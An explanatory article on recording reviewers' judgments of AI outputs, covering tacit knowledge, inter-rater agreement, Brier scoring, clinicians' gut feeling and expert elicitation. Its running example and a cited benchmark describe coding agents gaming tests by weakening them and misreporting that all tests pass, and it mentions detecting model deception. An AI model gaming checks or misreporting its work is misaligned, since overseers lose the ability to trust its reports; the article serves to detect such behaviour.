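# Recording reviewers' judgment of AI outputs so that it can be checked later

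## What reviewers judge and what they leave unrecorded

Reviewers of artificial intelligence (AI) outputs judge what an AI system has written or done. They compare chatbot answers, grade solutions, read the logs of AI agents, and approve or overrule automated advice. Developers use these verdicts to train models, measure their performance and decide whether to release a system. Reviewers often reach a verdict by intuition and record only the verdict. Doctors, lawyers, auditors and forecasters have tried recording more at the moment of judgment, such as a probability, a written reason, scores on separate criteria or a dated journal entry. Such records may make judgment more consistent and easier to check. They may also change what an expert notices, because putting an impression into words takes attention away from the material.

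Suppose a reviewer reads the transcript of a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own. The agent's task was to fix a bug. It ends by reporting that all tests pass, and the log shows that they do. The reviewer looks back through the edits and commands, feels that something is off, and rejects the work, but the database records only the word "reject".

Six months later, a colleague wants to know whether that was a good call. The agent may have weakened the tests instead of fixing the code, or the reviewer may have disliked the patch's style or misread a line. The colleague can't tell which from the one word on file.

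The reviewer could have recorded much more. A probability, such as an 80% chance that the repair fails on inputs the tests do not cover, could be scored later against what happened. The reviewer could also have marked passages and added a sentence of explanation, so that a second reader would know where to look and what to look for. Separate scores for correctness, honesty of the final report and obedience to instructions would show which of these the work failed on. Software could have logged the time taken automatically, which would at least show whether the reviewer had time to read the whole transcript.

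### Who the reviewers are

Preference raters supply the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the answers people choose. They usually record little. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method, a typical entry holds a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. The raters need no special knowledge. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared responses and were told to rely only on their own opinion, not on an outside scoring guide. Such judgments have no external truth to be checked against, so a later check can only test whether the rater would give the same answer again.

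The MultiPref dataset, used in *ResponseRank* (2025), keeps a fuller record. Four people judge each pair of responses, two of them with a graduate degree in the subject. Each states separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and marks the overall preference as clear or slight. The dataset also records the time each person spent. But developers can publish less detail than they collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes how the makers of HelpSteer2 first released only the mean of five raters' scores and added the individual scores later. The same paper cites an analysis showing that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Academic researchers also omit details. In the 2022–2025 portion of the survey *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), about two thirds of entries give the number of annotators,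 and only a quarter give the number of items each one judged.

Domain experts grade answers that laypeople could not. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle danger, two experts independently passed or failed 400 responses, then settled their differences to produce one consensus label for each. A single label is convenient for benchmark users, but it does not show which responses the experts initially disagreed on. Commercial graders work under time limits. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report by Varsha Bansal in which a rater of Google's Gemini models says her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. If her scores were saved without timings, those from before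 and after the change would look alike.

Reviewers who read agent transcripts do the most work per verdict. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, annotators read every screenshot, thought and action before judging whether the agent had done its task. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers discussed the runs on which the three disagreed. This took about 800 hours in total. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers of industrial agents spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript. They looked for fabricated information, then noted whether they agreed with an AI judge about its type and location.

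The last group is staff who approve or override AI recommendations in daily work, such as a loan officer, a nurse, or a programmer whose coding assistant needs permission to run a command. Some have a legal duty to document the review. Many leave only a click, a name and a time. An approval is especially hard to interpret afterwards, because people tend to become passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge, which psychologists call automation bias, and the record does not show whether they checked the recommendation carefully or approved it by reflex.

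### Knowing more than one can tell

Reviewers leave some of their judgments unrecorded partly because they are short of time. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a deeper explanation in *The Tacit Dimension*, where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguished two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as a friend's face, while relying on particulars, such as the set of the eyes, without attending to them. The person can describe what they attend to, but can describe the particulars they rely on only badly or not at all. British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial features, and even then used the picture as only one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to practise at the bedside before they can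 recognise it.

A reviewer's verdict is a tacit judgment if it rests on cues the reviewer has not stated and may be unable to state. For example, an experienced programmer who says "something is off" may be reacting to a fix that is too short for the bug, or to a test run that finished too fast, without having consciously identified either.

Polanyi's paper also describes experiments in which certain nonsense syllables preceded an electric shock. Subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when the experimenters questioned them. So when an employer asks for reasons, a sound verdict can come with a false explanation. Polanyi held that someone who concentrates on the particulars loses the whole, as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, but that taking a whole apart deepens understanding if the person then puts it together again. On this theory,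 spelling things out can do harm or good, and only experiments can settle which is more common in a given task.

### When an unexplained verdict deserves trust

People can have real tacit knowledge, but they can also easily feel that they know something when they don't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines how an outsider could tell the two apart. Klein had spent his career admiring the intuition of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had spent his documenting errors of intuition, yet they found that they agreed on most of the substance.

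In their best example of skill, neonatal intensive care nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not describe how. Interviewers asked them to recall particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition of this quality requires a regular environment, with stable links between cues a person can perceive and what happens next, and a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Fire commanders and nurses largely meet both conditions. People who forecast political events years ahead or pick individual stocks do not, because they have almost no reliable cues to learn. Settings where feedback misleads are worse. An early twentieth-century physician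 seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Confidence does not help much in telling skilled intuitions from unskilled ones, since a person can feel equally sure of both. A good record at a similar task does not help much either. Auditors who are expert on hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, though this example comes from a personal communication to the two psychologists, not a published experiment.

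Grading a mathematics answer against a known solution easily meets both of these conditions. Reviewing the coding transcript probably meets the first, because an agent that tampers with tests leaves traces in its edits, and a bad repair eventually breaks. It often fails the second, because the reviewer has moved on to other transcripts by the time the software breaks and never hears about it. An employer could fix this by sending the outcomes back to the reviewer.

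In other tasks, the defects in feedback are harder to repair. Staff who override a recommendation rarely find out what would have happened if they had followed it. A loan officer, for example, doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. As with the physician, a reviewer looking for deception hears about the clumsy attempts but not the successful ones. New models also appear often, and the patterns that revealed deception in one may be absent from its successor. Feedback on research proposals may take years or never come. An unexplained "reject" may still have value in such tasks, but an employer has less reason to accept one on the strength of the reviewer's experience.

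### Consistency, accuracy and auditability

People who call reviewers "reliable" often fail to distinguish three properties. Consistency is how closely a reviewer's verdicts agree with their own earlier verdicts, or with those of other reviewers, on the same material. Accuracy is how closely the verdicts match the truth or a later outcome. Auditability is how well someone else can later establish how a reviewer reached a verdict and test whether it was sound.

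A reviewer can be consistent without being useful, as one who rejected every transcript longer than 200 lines would be. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *Position*, a critique of the data behind RLHF. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently but judge a different quality from the one the developer intended. A wrong verdict can still be open to audit. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that an existing benchmark had recorded as successes and found that eight were failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured by a mobile screenshot. The expert could catch such errors because the benchmark's makers had kept the screenshots and actions along with the verdicts.

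Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It corrects raw agreement for the matches that luck alone would produce. Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 100 coding transcripts:

| | B rejects | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A accepts | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, so observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Chance agreement, p_e, follows from how often each reviewer uses each label. If A and B handed out their rejections at random, both would reject 0.18 × 0.17 = 0.03 of the transcripts and both would accept 0.82 × 0.83 = 0.68, which makes about 0.71 altogether. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the reviewers actually fill:

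κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the reviewers' 85% agreement rate comes from easy acceptances. At least one reviewer rejected 25 of the transcripts, and both rejected only 10 of those. If each had rejected half of the 100 transcripts and they had still agreed on 85, kappa would have been 0.70. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows who was right about the 15 transcripts they disagreed on.

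### How often reviewers repeat themselves

Few datasets allow a direct test of whether reviewers agree with themselves, because the same person rarely sees the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one. Participants compared two answers to their own query, one of which used stored personal information about them, and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They could add an optional note. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

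The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons. The measure was also strict in counting a move to "about the same" as a change. The split by strength of preference is more informative. Participants repeated a first choice of "much better" 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) and a first choice of "slightly better" 58.6% of the time (17 of 29). The groups are too small to measure that gap precisely, but because of it the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. They could do this because the form recorded the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

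A second check gave similar results on a different question. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated on a five-point scale how alike two responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of ratings that people in many countries gave to chatbot replies, for near-identical exchanges that one person had rated more than once. They found 683 pairs. In 136 of them, about a fifth, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

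The team sorted 44 of these conflicts, all involving word-for-word identical exchanges, by probable cause. It attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming an opinion on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. These counts don't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the team selected the cases for their inconsistency. The team also inferred the causes from its own reading of the content. The rater may have found the Kanye West answer balanced one day and evasive the next. The scores alone cannot confirm this, but a sentence of explanation from the rater each time might have.

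Such inconsistencies do not always cancel out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The team leaves open whether a model trained on the filtered data would behave better.

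### How often reviewers agree with each other

Agreement between reviewers ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. At the high end, nine annotators rated 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), with a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators applying safety criteria written for each case disagreed on only 6 of 216 agent transcripts. The researchers left out those 6 when they compared an AI judge with the human verdicts. This is common practice, but it removes the cases where a second opinion would be most informative.

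The closest match to the coding-agent example is *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). Three software engineers read generated transcripts of coding agents and looked for reward hacking, where an agent passes the test without doing the task. They recorded whether it was present, what type it was and how hard it was to detect. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82, far above the 0.48 in the worked example. But these engineers knew what they were looking for and had a set of named categories to sort it into. Even so, they rejected more samples in the categories that require interpretation.

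Comparisons of people with AI judges support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Final Answers*, human and AI judges agreed moderately to substantially on fabrications about procedure, scope and fact, but only slightly on faulty references and faulty logic. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that automatic verifiers agreed with human labels less on how an agent worked than on whether it succeeded. A reviewer who suspects that "something is off" in a run whose tests all pass is judging how the agent worked.

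In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers saw each proposal. They gave it three scores from 1 to 5, rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, and wrote comments. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their judgments. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

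Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they marked as strongly confident, though this figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Agreement was lower for strongly confident judgments before discussion (59%) and for all judgments after discussion (49%). The 68% figure is in slight tension with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, but the two are compatible because colleagues can agree and still be wrong about which research will succeed.

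For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%, though different people may have scored the two proposals in a pair. The estimate is 83% for the 50 pairs in which one other researcher scored both proposals. Both estimates cover only clear cases, so the 53% is a better guide to how often experts agree when they judge such work alone.

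The team also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort the reasons for disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers held different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. The same pair of scores, such as a 2 and a 4, can result from a misreading, which calls for a correction, or from a difference over priorities, which does not.

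## Recording confidence as a number and scoring it later

The researchers who judged proposals for *TASTE* marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. These words are hard to check, because one person's "strong" may be another's "medium" and no outcome can prove either person wrong. A probability takes about as long to write, and an employer can score it once the truth is known. The reviewer of the coding transcript would record "80% likely to be flawed" instead of "reject", without giving a reason.

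A reviewer's stated probability that an output is flawed is the simplest record that a later outcome can test. It suits tacit judgment, because the reviewer can rely on cues without naming them. Scoring it requires a definition of "flawed" that someone can apply later, such as "the repair fails on at least one valid input within six months". This kind of record helps with accuracy much more than with auditability. A colleague can learn from a file of scored probabilities how far to trust the reviewer's hunches, but can't tell what made the reviewer suspicious in any one case.

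### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual penalty for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the output was flawed and 0 if it was sound. A reviewer who gives an 80% chance that an output is flawed scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it turns out flawed and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it turns out sound. Lower scores are better. The employer averages them over many outputs.

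Suppose a reviewer privately believes that an output is 70% likely to be flawed, and wonders whether to say 90% in order to sound decisive. The reviewer can work out the expected penalty for each answer:

- Saying 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- Saying 90%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

In general, a reviewer who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the reviewer is about the case, and it doesn't depend on what they report. The term (p − q)² is zero only if they report what they believe. Understating confidence adds as much to the expected penalty as overstating it by the same amount, so reporting 50% would also bring the expected penalty to 0.25.

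Statisticians call a score with this property proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting their true belief, as Wilson (2008) explains in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*. A score is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The unsquared difference is not proper. Under that rule the same reviewer, who is 70% sure, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so an employer who used it would be training reviewers to feign certainty.

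### Calibration and discrimination

An honest probability can still be a poor one. The average Brier score mixes two qualities that an employer will want to see separately. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the outputs a reviewer rates at 80%, about 80% should prove flawed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to flawed outputs than to sound ones. Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 100 transcripts, 20 of which are flawed:

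| Reviewer | Stated probability | Actually flawed | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% for 20, 5% for the other 80 | 16 of 20, 4 of 80 | 0.07 |
| C | 100% for 20, 30% for the other 80 | 16 of 20, 4 of 80 | 0.13 |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which transcripts to reject. C sorts the transcripts exactly as well as B but overstates the danger in both groups. An employer who has kept the records can correct C's numbers by reading "100%" as 80% and "30%" as 5%, but no such correction would help with A's.

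Brier scores can mislead in other ways. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to adding up scores case by case because the total can hide poor calibration. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of an unfamiliar coin gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times, but simply counting the heads would reveal the problem. Scores also depend on the difficulty of the material, so a reviewer who gets the hard transcripts may score worse than a weaker colleague who gets the easy ones. Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 expert forecasts in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* and found that differences between questions accounted for more of the variance than differences between experts.

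Scoring also works poorly when flaws are rare. If two outputs in 1,000 are flawed, a reviewer who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.2% every time, without reading anything, gets a nearly perfect average score of 0.002. Medical researchers, who also look for rare events, mostly judge hunches by other measures.

### Doctors' and nurses' hunches

In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), family doctors and paediatricians in Flanders recorded two judgments about each of 3,890 children with an acute illness. One was their clinical impression, meaning whether the history and examination pointed to something serious. The other was their gut feeling, an intuition that something was wrong even if they were unsure why. They recorded both at the end of the consultation, before any further tests or referral. A panel that did not know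 what the doctors had written later used hospital records to decide which children had had a serious infection, and identified 21.

The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 of the children, but six of these ended up in hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had noted a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. That is 33% of the seriously ill children and 1.3% of the others. The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 25.5, though with so few ill children the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 8 and 82. The chance of serious infection was about 0.2% overall and about 4% when the doctor had noted a gut feeling. Acting on every such feeling could have caught two of the six missed cases, with 44 false alarms.

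The doctor, like the reviewer whose transcript shows every test passing, has reassuring explicit evidence but still has a doubt. In Flanders the doubt was usually wrong, but it still identified a small group of children who deserved a second look. Of the features on the form, a history of convulsions had the strongest link with gut feeling, followed by other strong links such as a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. All the features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra tests may have led to some of the admissions that were then counted as evidence that the feeling was right.

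Other studies found gut feeling less useful. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, whom 518 clinicians assessed in English general practices. After the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other recorded factors, gut feeling no longer predicted which children would get worse, though it was associated with more antibiotic prescriptions and referrals. The hunch may have added nothing to the measured signs, or prompt treatment may have prevented some of the bad outcomes that would have proved it right. In a hospital emergency department, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that a gut feeling of serious illness had limited value, especially when it came from trainee doctors, while a sense of reassurance was a useful sign that the child had no serious bacterial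 infection. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* reports an intermediate result for general practitioners' sense of alarm about cancer and other serious diseases, with a likelihood ratio of 2.8. That is modest, but enough to more than double a starting probability of 8.4%.

Nurses have recorded hunches on a much larger scale. For *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the patient was not deteriorating, and 2 to 4 expressed rising concern. The nurses gave no reasons, and the score, called the "Worry Factor", was not entered in the medical record. The researchers collected it for 31,159 patient-shifts, 93% of the expected total.

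On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. This rose to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a 4 alone. The likelihood ratios were 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a 4 alone. (The paper's discussion gives the figure of 40 for scores of 3 and above, which its results do not support.) The score also discriminated well, with an area under the curve between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the levels. This figure is roughly the chance that a patient about to need intensive care has a higher score than one who isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nurses never stated a probability, but the hospital could now attach one to each level of worry, just as an employer could correct reviewer C.

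Clinicians without access to the scores also re-examined 492 episodes in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and confirmed deterioration in 77% of them. The rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the rest, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs practice with feedback. When a senior nurse scored the same patient independently, the two nurses agreed on the exact level 70% of the time and on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. Nearly all patients were stable, so much of the 93% agreement could have occurred by chance.

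The nurses' worry may have caused some of the transfers that it seemed to predict in this study. The treating doctors did not have the scores, but worried nurses called them in more than nine cases out of ten. All four wards used the form, so the study also cannot show whether filling it in made nurses look more closely. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared the Worry Factor with published results for scores based on vital signs, not with such a score for the same patients.

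A Dutch team made the more direct comparison. Its form breaks worry into nine indicators: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, the patient reporting feeling unwell, and the nurse's own subjective impression (*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, 2018). Nurses on three surgical wards filled it in every shift or whenever they were worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care or died unexpectedly. Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues report in *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (2017) that nurses had worried more often about these patients than about the others, even when vital signs had barely changed. Adding the nine indicators to a vital-sign score improved its predictions. This is the best evidence here that a recorded hunch can add to measured signs, though the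 nine indicators also partly record the reasons for the hunch.

Data from the same wards could not show whether worry led nurses to call for medical help too often. The word "worry" is also vague. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 articles in *When Nurses Worry* because its meaning is not always clear. If a reviewer of AI outputs logged "worry: 3", the entry would be vague in the same way. Recording the probability of a defined event avoids this problem. Nurses also get quicker feedback than most reviewers of AI outputs.

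### Combining the estimates of several experts

Many decisions rest on the judgment of a group, so someone has to combine several people's numbers into one. Methods for doing this by fixed rules are called structured expert elicitation. They differ mainly in how much they rely on discussion, arithmetic and testing the experts.

In a Delphi study, experts send their estimates to a mediator, who returns an anonymous summary of the group's answers. The experts then revise their estimates, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior colleague from dominating, but estimates may still converge because people dislike being outliers. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their own judgments, then discuss them face to face with a facilitator. They then settle on one probability distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might reasonably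 hold.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion, without requiring consensus. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses its largest disagreements. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), this stage is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. For each quantity, experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

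These procedures produce a good record of what each expert thought before and after hearing the others, but none requires a test of how well the experts estimate. The mathematician Roger Cooke built such a test into what he called the classical model, which analysts have used for nuclear accidents, melting ice sheets and volcanic eruptions.

### Cooke's classical model

The experts answer questions about uncertain quantities by stating quantiles, usually three. An expert asked how many of 500 new transcripts contain a fabricated test result might answer 10, 25 and 60. This means the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 25, and a 95% chance that it is below 60. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

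Organisers mix the questions of real interest with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one that nobody can answer when it is asked but whose answer will later become known. Experts do not need to know the answer, only to give a range that reflects how much they know. Organisers commonly use ten seed questions.

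The calibration score measures whether the true answers fell into the four bins as often as they should have. For N seed questions, let p_k be the probability that belongs to bin k and s_k the share of true answers that landed there. The analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. With 20 seed questions, about two true answers should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, one on each side. If four do (two above, two below, and eight in each middle bin), T is 1.8 and the score is 0.62. If eight do, four on each side, T is 12.4 and the score is 0.006. Ranges that are clearly too narrow cut the score a hundredfold.

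An expert could avoid missing the true answer by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of the extended interval that bin k covers, the information for one question is Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k), and the score is the average over the seed questions. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

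An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Suppose the expert with the wide ranges scored 0.62 for calibration and the expert with the narrow ranges scored 0.006. Multiplying these by their information scores gives 0.14 and 0.007, so the first expert gets about twenty times the weight of the second. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less.

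Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different ones, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product.

The combination is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but gives much worse results, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value.

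### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The case for testing experts is strong. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) looked at 516 experts from 49 studies conducted since 2006. Although all of them were answering questions from their own fields, only 133 gave answers that a standard statistical test (at the 5% level) would accept as coming from a calibrated person.

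Researchers have disputed since at least 2008 whether unequal weights improve on a simple average. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme gives experts a reason to be honest on each question, and whether it works on questions that weren't used to set the weights. It may not give them a reason to be honest on each question, because the calibration score depends on the whole set of answers. An expert who suspects that their earlier ranges were too wide can gain by giving one that is sure to miss. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty is the best policy over a long series of questions, but this is a weaker guarantee than that of the Brier score, which rewards honesty on each question.

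It is harder to tell how well the weights work, because the quantities of real interest usually stay unknown. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. The earliest tests left out one question at a time. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then none across 40.

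Cooke argues that testing performance weights on one left-out question is unfair to them. Suppose a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert always gave heads an 80% chance and another always gave it 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If one tail is left out as the test, the remaining tosses contain an extra head. If the weights depend on how well each expert's forecasts fit those tosses, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined chance of tails then drops to 32%, although the left-out toss was a tail. Leaving out a head lowers the combined chance of heads to 32% in the same way.

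Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in a later update by Cooke and colleagues. Such results would almost never occur by chance. But the advantage came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Performance weights therefore offer little benefit to a decision-maker who is mainly worried about overconfidence.

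Evidence on single best estimates is also mixed. Cooke (2008), replying to critics, reported no significant difference between performance and equal weighting in how close the median came to the truth. The 2020 analysis found a small advantage for performance weighting. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted combination of full distributions. Most of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Weighting them by performance reduced the error by a further factor of about 1.13.

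To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers were a random mix of the panel's. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. So some experts really are better than others, although this does not establish that ten seed questions are enough to identify them.

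Calleo (2026) warns in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent, though they often share a cause, such as the same economic indicator in several regions. One surprise can make many answers wrong at once. In simulations with related seed questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, so some of the experts who failed the test may just have been unlucky.

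Cooke co-wrote the most favourable analyses, but the data are public, and the result in 42 of 49 studies is hard to dismiss. The extra work is a serious objection for an employer with a small panel. Hanea and Nane describe the method as "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and an equal average of honestly stated distributions already gives much of the improvement. Scored seed questions are still useful to someone who weights everyone equally, because they show whether anyone on the panel is well calibrated.

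### Expert estimates of AI risk

Since 2025, researchers have used structured elicitation to estimate the risks of AI systems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data*, published that March, described a hypothetical language model to cybersecurity experts by showing them the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group with this model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers repeated the question with harder tasks to obtain a curve that converts benchmark scores into risk.

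*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the IDEA protocol on a larger scale, with nine experts chosen largely for their availability. Its ransomware model has ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written rationale. Experts who have to provide so many answers may think less carefully about the later ones.

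These studies recorded confidence in detail but were not designed to score it. The protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a private estimate with a rationale, a discussion, a second estimate and aggregation, but no seed questions, which are questions with known answers. The main estimates are also conditional on a model of a certain ability, and nobody publishes a criminal group's success rate. Without seed questions, a reader can examine the nine experts' reasons but has no measure of how well calibrated they are. Most experts in Cooke's studies had poor results, which suggests that this matters.

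Suitable people are also scarce. Participants in a workshop on risk modelling noted that few experts know both a risk domain and AI development well (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). People and AI systems answer the same questions on some forecasting benchmarks, but these benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

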